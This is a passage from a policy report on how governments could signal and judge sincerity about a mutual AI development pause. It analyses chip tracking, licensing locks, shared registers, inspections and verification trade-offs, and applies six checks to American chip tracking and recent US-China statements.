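Building tools that cover only chips abroad could even make a rival more suspicious. A sincere government usually has a reason to cover its own chips as well, so suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of sincere governments would build such tools and 80% of insincere ones would. If the rival's analysts start with a 30% chance that the builder is sincere, then out of 100 governments, 15 sincere ones and 56 insincere ones would build the tools, and the analysts should lower their estimate to 21%. The estimate would fall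 whenever insincere governments are more likely than sincere ones to build the tools.

### Putting the uses into the test

In the earlier example with invented figures, the insincere builder would pay up to $7 billion and the sincere one up to $8 billion, before counting any other uses. Suppose that export control, trade leverage and intelligence are together worth $3 billion to either builder, and that being able to halt only other countries is worth another $2 billion to the insincere one.

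| Uses counted | Most the insincere builder would pay | Most the sincere builder would pay | Costs that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 billion | $8 billion | Above $7 billion, up to $8 billion |
| The three shared uses | $10 billion | $11 billion | Above $10 billion, up to $11 billion |
| Shared uses and a one-sided pause | $12 billion | $11 billion | None |

With the three shared uses, a separating cost still exists, but infrastructure that costs at most $3.7 billion falls even further short of it. The shared uses would also cover most of that cost. With the one-sided use, an official could not restore the signal by spending more, because a sincere builder would drop out before an insincere one.

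A cheap programme is already a weak signal, so having other uses weakens it only a little. Other uses do more to weaken measures that work as signals because they are politically difficult. For example, if Congress required American companies to register their chips in order to catch domestic smugglers, the companies' resistance would be weaker evidence that anybody expected a pause.

### How Beijing has read tracking and kill switches

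On 31 July 2025, less than three months after Cotton introduced his bill, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, as well as American experts who had said that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

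Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's website that its chips did not and should not have kill switches. He argued that such features would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a lesson. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20.

Beijing therefore treated chip tracking as a means of control and possible sabotage. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so the regulator had a reason to raise the alarm even if it wasn't fully convinced. The worry was still reasonable, because the bill that prompted it would apply to foreign buyers but not to American data centres, and American security specialists have made a milder version of the same argument about vulnerabilities.

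Chinese comments on the Nvidia scandal in November 2026 add little. The Korea Times reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the espionage allegations unfounded and an attempt to smear Beijing, but he was talking about spying, not the Act.

Nvidia's denial makes it harder to introduce a licensing lock later. The company has told its customers that chips should not contain kill switches, and a lock that stops unlicensed chips is hard to distinguish from a kill switch. If Washington ordered such a lock, Beijing could quote Nvidia against it. Washington would probably be just as suspicious if Huawei's exported chips needed regular permission from China to run.

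### The case for relying on other uses

The opposing argument is that a government will never pay for halt infrastructure unless it has a more immediate use. The Chip Security Act is evidence for this view. Its House sponsors and cosponsors include Republicans such as John Moolenaar, the chair of the House select committee on China, and Democrats such as Ted Lieu, and it passed its committee without a recorded vote against. A bill to prepare for a pause would have had a much smaller coalition. Rehman, who supports a pause treaty, still wants the Act, and argues that Commerce's record of chips and users should be mandatory rather than optional because it could help verify a treaty later.

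Other uses also keep the tools running. An agency that catches smugglers has supporters in Congress, and inspectors with nothing to inspect would not, so the agency's register is more likely to be up to date when a pause begins. Other uses therefore make a rival more confident that the builder could pause, though less sure what it intends.

Export control may also be moving closer to what a pause requires. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Eastland describes it as a first step towards blocking their access to clusters that could train advanced models. Besides locating chips, officials who enforce that rule have to know who is using a cluster and whether it is large enough for a major training run, which inspectors would also need to know in a pause.

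The strength of this argument depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. If it relies on certificates from American companies, a pause could reuse almost nothing, because Beijing would not accept those certificates. If it relies on signals from the chips, a pause could reuse the network of landmarks and the working software. The software could run on the same chips in American data centres, so extending it there would be mainly a legal and political task. Enforcement officers might still resist sharing the system with Beijing, since that would reveal how they catch smugglers working for Chinese buyers.

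The opposing argument is convincing for the register and location checks. Building them would not reveal much about a government's intentions, and having them early would save time in a pause, whatever the original motive. An official who refused an anti-smuggling budget to keep the signal clear would lose a useful capability for the sake of very weak evidence.

The argument is much weaker for licensing locks. Export controls have not yet led to one, and Nvidia deliberately left the ability to lock chips out of its software. The remaining motives for building a lock are trade leverage and a one-sided pause, and Beijing has good reason to reject a lock built for either. If Washington had already used it to win a tariff dispute, Beijing would be unlikely to let the same system control Chinese chips during a pause.

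## Presenting the infrastructure to a rival, and judging a rival's

Besides building the tools, a government can try to persuade a rival that it is ready to pause by letting the rival see how they work. It can also give up the uses of the tools that a government with no intention of pausing would most want. In both cases the main sacrifice is control and secrecy, not money. An analyst judging a foreign government can look for the same choices, because an insincere government would be the most reluctant to make them.

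### Giving up other uses

The most direct choice is for the builder to cover its own data centres first. An official could write the domestic register into the same law as export tracking, so that neither starts without the other. The country's AI companies would fight the law, and many sincere governments would lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would pass it. Analysts who start with a 30% chance that the builder is sincere should raise their estimate to 63% if the law passes. If it doesn't, they should lower it only to 22%, because most sincere governments would have failed too.

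A state could register every commercial data centre but exempt those of its armed forces and intelligence agencies, where it would probably put forbidden work. A domestic register is also weaker evidence when it comes from a government that already supervises its companies closely.

A second choice is who holds the keys that sign chip licences. Cryptographers can split a signing key among three holders so that any two can issue a licence but none can do so alone. The table assumes a lock covers the builder's own chips.

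| Who must sign | Can the builder keep its chips running during a pause? | Can the rival stop the builder's chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | Yes | No |
| Builder and rival | Only if the rival agrees | Yes, by refusing to sign |
| Any two of builder, rival and a neutral body | Only if one of the others agrees | Only if the neutral body also refuses |

The third arrangement is the most practical, because neither government can cheat or sabotage the other by itself. The builder, however, can no longer use the lock on its own to win a trade dispute or to halt other countries' chips while its own keep running. In the earlier worked example, that second use left no cost that would distinguish a sincere builder from an insincere one. Giving it up would still not make the tools expensive enough to reveal the builder's intent, so the rival should look at the control the builder has given up.

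Splitting the key does nothing about chips that the builder secretly makes without a lock. It also can't be done until locks exist, which will take years. In the meantime, a government could pass a law requiring a second signature on any future lock, but a later government could repeal it.

The third choice is to keep the register and inspectors apart from export control. A separate agency would have its own staff and a legal bar on passing its data to smuggling investigators or intelligence services. If that meant duplicating the register's staff, it would cost $7 million to $36 million a year on the earlier budget. The larger drawback is political, since these tools win votes in Congress because they help catch smugglers. A rival also cannot check that the agency obeys the bar on sharing data.

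Keeping the inspectorate separate from agencies that work against the rival probably matters most before an agreement. The United States put its INF inspection agency inside the Defense Department, and the Soviet Union accepted its inspectors because the treaty spelled out what they could do. Without such a treaty, Beijing would see an inspectorate run by the export enforcement bureau as a branch of export enforcement.

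### Letting the rival look

Publishing the budget is the easiest way to show what the tools are for, provided the government lists domestic inspectors and jointly designed equipment separately from smuggling enforcement. A rival can then track several years of spending on items needed only for a pause.

But a published budget also reveals how little a government has built. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Britain opposed arms inspections between the world wars, partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. An official with 30 inspectors and a half-finished database may hesitate to publish a budget for the same reason.

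A rival can learn more from a trial visit than from a budget. A ten-day visit to a data centre by 20 foreign technicians would cost about €2.4 million even at the IAEA's rate per inspector-day, but the loss of secrecy matters more. As in the 1988 joint nuclear experiment, the visitors would learn about the host's site as well as the measurements. The host can reduce that risk by choosing a commercial data centre with no government work in it, but the visitors will then learn nothing about the sites that worry them most. They will still learn how the host's instruments work, which would help them evade the same instruments at home.

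Finally, a government can offer to open its sites if the rival opens the same number. Opening a few sites at a time limits the damage if the rival backs out. A state with 300 large sites could open ten per round, so a rival that stopped after the first round would have seen ten sites and shown ten of its own.

The weakness is that an insincere government can demand terms it expects the rival to refuse, and then blame the rival for refusing. Coe and Vaynman describe a case in which a government may have proposed unacceptable terms without meaning to. In the first INF negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related facility at any time. American policymakers later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and industrial secrets. Before sending an offer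 on data centres, an official should therefore ask the intelligence agencies and the AI companies whether they could accept the rival's inspectors on the same terms.

### Transparency and security

An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but monitoring can also reveal other weaknesses, and a state will refuse it if the rival could use what it learns to attack or get ahead. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason that states so rarely agree to limit arms. Every step that lets a rival inspect the infrastructure has the same problem.

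They model a state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the small discount on later payoffs, the first state keeps to the deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects a failed round. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for keeping the deal. G is how much more the cheat gets by succeeding than it gets once the deal has collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the chance that the cheating is detected multiplied by the reward the cheat would lose. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

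For a pause, "arming" means training a forbidden AI model. For example, if λ is 10%, S is 5, G is 30 and k is 0.5, the right side is 2.5, and the state keeps to the pause as long as inspectors have at least a 44% chance of detecting a failed attempt. The model assumes that everyone learns of a success at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its power in bargaining. But a state might be able to keep a trained AI model secret. The first λ on the left would then drop out, and inspectors would need a 56% chance.

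Security limits how much monitoring a host can allow. Suppose the host could let inspectors reach a 70% chance of detection before they learned so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Any chance of detection between 44% and 70% would then work. But if better algorithms raise the chance that a secret training run succeeds from 10% to 15%, the required chance of detection rises to 76%, and no level of monitoring satisfies both governments. Besides using up lead time, waiting may therefore raise the openness a pause needs beyond what either side will allow.

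Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different settings, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In the 1920s, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count from outside the shipyards. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, where checking compliance would have required inspectors.

Iraq is the most useful case for judging a refusal. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors looked for banned weapons there while the United States was covertly trying to overthrow the government. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to its most sensitive sites. American officials took this as evidence that it was still hiding something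 banned, and their mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

Secrecy can also be a poor excuse for refusing inspections. When Soviet leaders reconsidered inspections in the mid-1980s, they decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. When a rival refuses inspection, an analyst needs to consider what it might be hiding besides military secrets.

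Better instruments can ease the trade-off. For the INF Treaty, American officials devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. The equivalent for a pause would be a sealed meter that totals a site's undeclared chip-hours and reports only whether they are over the limit. One yes-or-no answer a day is 365 bits a year, about as much information as 45 letters of text. Such a meter would be hard to build, because the host has to be sure that it sends nothing else, and the visitors have to be sure that the host has not fed it false readings.

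A neutral monitor could see everything and report only whether a state was complying, and the same body might hold the third licence key. Both governments would have to trust it, though, and Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq. They also expect more open societies to need less intrusive inspections, because outsiders already know more about them. That gives China a reason to want fewer inspections than the United States does, even if both are equally sincere.

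Another option is to give up civilian uses to make checking easier. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell army lorries from commercial ones. Switching off every large AI cluster would simplify a pause in the same way, but few governments would accept the loss.

### AI chips and other dual-use technology

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 kinds of technology that states have used to arm themselves, nearly all of which also have civilian uses. It scores each one on how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. Inspection is also riskier if the technology is widely used, because inspectors come across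 more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited access |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone". For a pause, inspectors have to tell forbidden training from ordinary AI work, but the same reasoning applies, and AI chips seem to belong in the dead zone. An H100 used to train a model is physically identical to one used to answer customers' questions. Both come from the same factory, and an owner can switch a chip between the two jobs within minutes. Banks, hospitals and armies all use such chips, often through the same cloud companies.

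Halt infrastructure could move AI chips out of that corner. If locks stopped most chips from exchanging data quickly in large groups, only a few declared clusters could train big models, and inspectors could concentrate on those. Owners could also keep these clusters in separate buildings, away from customers' data and government work. AI chips would then be more like aircraft, which are widely used but which states have managed to limit without inspecting every hangar.

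This kind of spending is also better evidence of intent than tracking. A government gains little from making its own training clusters easier for foreigners to recognise unless it expects foreigners to check them. Doing so would make its data centres slower and less flexible, and researchers still regard the locks it needs as speculative.

The scores are judgements, and Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology constrains agreements, with politics and the balance of power held equal. States agreed to limit nuclear technology even though its peaceful and military uses are hard to separate. But nuclear plants are few and specialised, whereas a pause would involve a large part of the digital economy.

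### Who makes the offer, and who reads it

Reactions to the same offer may depend on who makes it. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, studies when hawks, who favour confrontation, and doves, who favour compromise, can make peace with a rival. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders do, so when a dove proposes a deal, they can't tell whether it serves the country or only the leader's taste for compromise. A hawk who proposes one is more believable, because a hawk would not normally want it.

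Leaders who face no real elections need that credibility less, so a dove among them has more room to act. Goldfien therefore expects foreign governments to prefer dealing with hawks in democracies and doves in autocracies. He finds this pattern in the end of the Cold War, with Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and in the peace between Israel and Egypt, with Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. Because the rivals succeeded in both cases, they show how such a pairing can work, but not how often hawks try and fail.

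For a pause, the theory suggests that the best sponsors of a register covering Texas and Virginia would be the members of Congress who want chips tracked to keep them from China. Voters would have less reason to think them soft on Beijing, and Beijing would have less reason to fear that Congress would reject the result. But these members are the least likely to want a pause. By Goldfien's reasoning, a Chinese hawk's support would carry no special weight in Beijing, because the senior officials who might constrain a Chinese leader already know a good deal about foreign affairs.

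How an observer reads a signal also depends on their existing opinions. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public, set in the context of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They found that the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart. Most theories instead assume that every observer reads a signal's cost in the same way.

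Even careful observers can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a builder is sincere, another thinks 60%, and both accept that sincere governments are one and a half times as likely as insincere ones to take the step they have just seen. Bayes' rule takes the first to 14% and the second to 69%, which widens the gap from 50 points to 55. Stronger evidence should narrow it. If sincere governments were nine times as likely to take the step, the estimates would rise to 50% and 93%. But if the sceptic decides that an insincere government would have done the same thing, the sceptic stays at 10% and the gap grows to 83 points. The builder has then spent its money persuading only the analyst who already thought it was probably sincere.

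Chinese intelligence analysts differ from members of the American public judging a deal with Iran because they work in teams and have to defend their conclusions. But they also work for leaders with opinions, and a ministry that has accused Nvidia of building backdoors is unlikely to start from 60%. Builders should therefore prefer steps that a sceptic can test without trusting them, such as letting visitors bring their own meters. Before the rival does anything, judges can take the easier step of writing down what would change their minds.

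### Six checks for an analyst

The checks below are original to this report. Each covers something that an outsider could observe and that an insincere builder would have reason to avoid.

1. Do the register, location checks and locks cover the builder's own largest data centres, including government ones?
2. Does changing a record or renewing a licence need anybody's consent besides the builder's?
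3. Does the law bar the use of the data for export enforcement and intelligence?
4. Has the builder paid for several years for parts that only a pause would need?
5. Have the rival's technicians worked inside the builder's sites with their own instruments?
6. Has the builder publicly promised to pause if its rival does, on terms it could accept itself?

The first two checks deserve the most weight, because they limit what the builder can do and are the hardest to explain by other motives. An analyst should not simply count the answers. A government with a strong interest in the rival's data centres might agree to joint visits, so a yes to the fifth check alone is compatible with spying. A no is also sometimes innocent, as it was in Iraq.

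The table applies the checks to American chip tracking in early December 2026 and to an imagined case. In the imagined case, the United States and China each register every domestic data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, both governments keep a copy of the records, and joint teams inspect the sites at short notice.

| Check | American chip tracking | Imagined joint register |
|---|---|---|
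| Own data centres | No, only chips abroad | Yes, except any exempted sites |
| Another party's consent | No | Yes, for changes to the records |
| Bar on other uses | No, the aim is to catch smugglers | Yes, but hard to verify |
| Years of payment | None for a pause | None at first |
| Rival's technicians inside | No | Yes |
| Public promise to pause | No | Not necessarily |

An analyst in Beijing should learn almost nothing from the first case about whether the United States is willing to pause, because the tracking stops at the border. An analyst who put the chance at 30% should leave it there or lower it a little. The analyst would be just as wrong to conclude that Washington has ruled out a pause, since a government open to one would probably want to catch smugglers too.

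The analyst can also watch for an amendment extending location checks to American data centres, or for a rule from Nvidia requiring its monitoring software in the United States. Representative Foster's planned bill on chip licences would be the most informative change if it applied to chips in the United States, and a bad sign if it applied only abroad.

The imagined register would be much stronger evidence, though its strength depends on the builder's position. Suppose that 20% of sincere governments would accept it and 4% of insincere ones would. Seeing a government accept would then raise the estimated probability that it is sincere from 30% to 68%. A government that is behind in AI has a stronger motive to accept in order to gather intelligence. If that motive led 10% of insincere governments to accept, the estimate would rise only to 46%.

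Exemptions could spoil the result for either side. If a state with 10 million H100-equivalents exempted military sites holding 2% of them, those chips would be enough for four clusters at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal covered Iran's civilian facilities but not its military bases, and they argue that imperfect monitoring may be enough to support a deal. Their argument is more reassuring for uranium, which takes large plants and a long time to enrich, than for chips, because a cluster can cross a training threshold in a day.

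Under the earlier budget, the register and inspectors would cost each government roughly $0.4 billion to $2.1 billion over five years. The evidence would come from the access the governments gave each other, not from the amount they spent.

### What Washington and Beijing say

Neither government has said it would pause. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology after President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026. The two sides also agreed on a channel to communicate about serious AI incidents. The White House did not make clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump has said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China.

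Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted them to show that two major powers could compete and lead responsibly at the same time. Sputnik reported no commitment to slow AI development, register chips or admit inspectors.

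Beijing has been no more forthcoming. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). China's main policy statement, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, says that AI should always remain under human control and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to obstruct other countries' AI development. Neither the initiative nor Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal for an international organisation for cooperation on AI called for a pause.

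An American chip lock would therefore run into an objection that Beijing published before Congress began work on the Chip Security Act. A Chinese proposal for joint inspection through a new international body would fit Beijing's stated position better, so it would be slightly weaker evidence that Beijing had changed its mind.

Both governments speak of human control, but this commits neither to anything an inspector could check. The incident channel could be more informative if the two sides defined an incident. If the definition included an undeclared training run above a set size, each government would need to know where its own large clusters were, and a domestic register would be the obvious way to find out.
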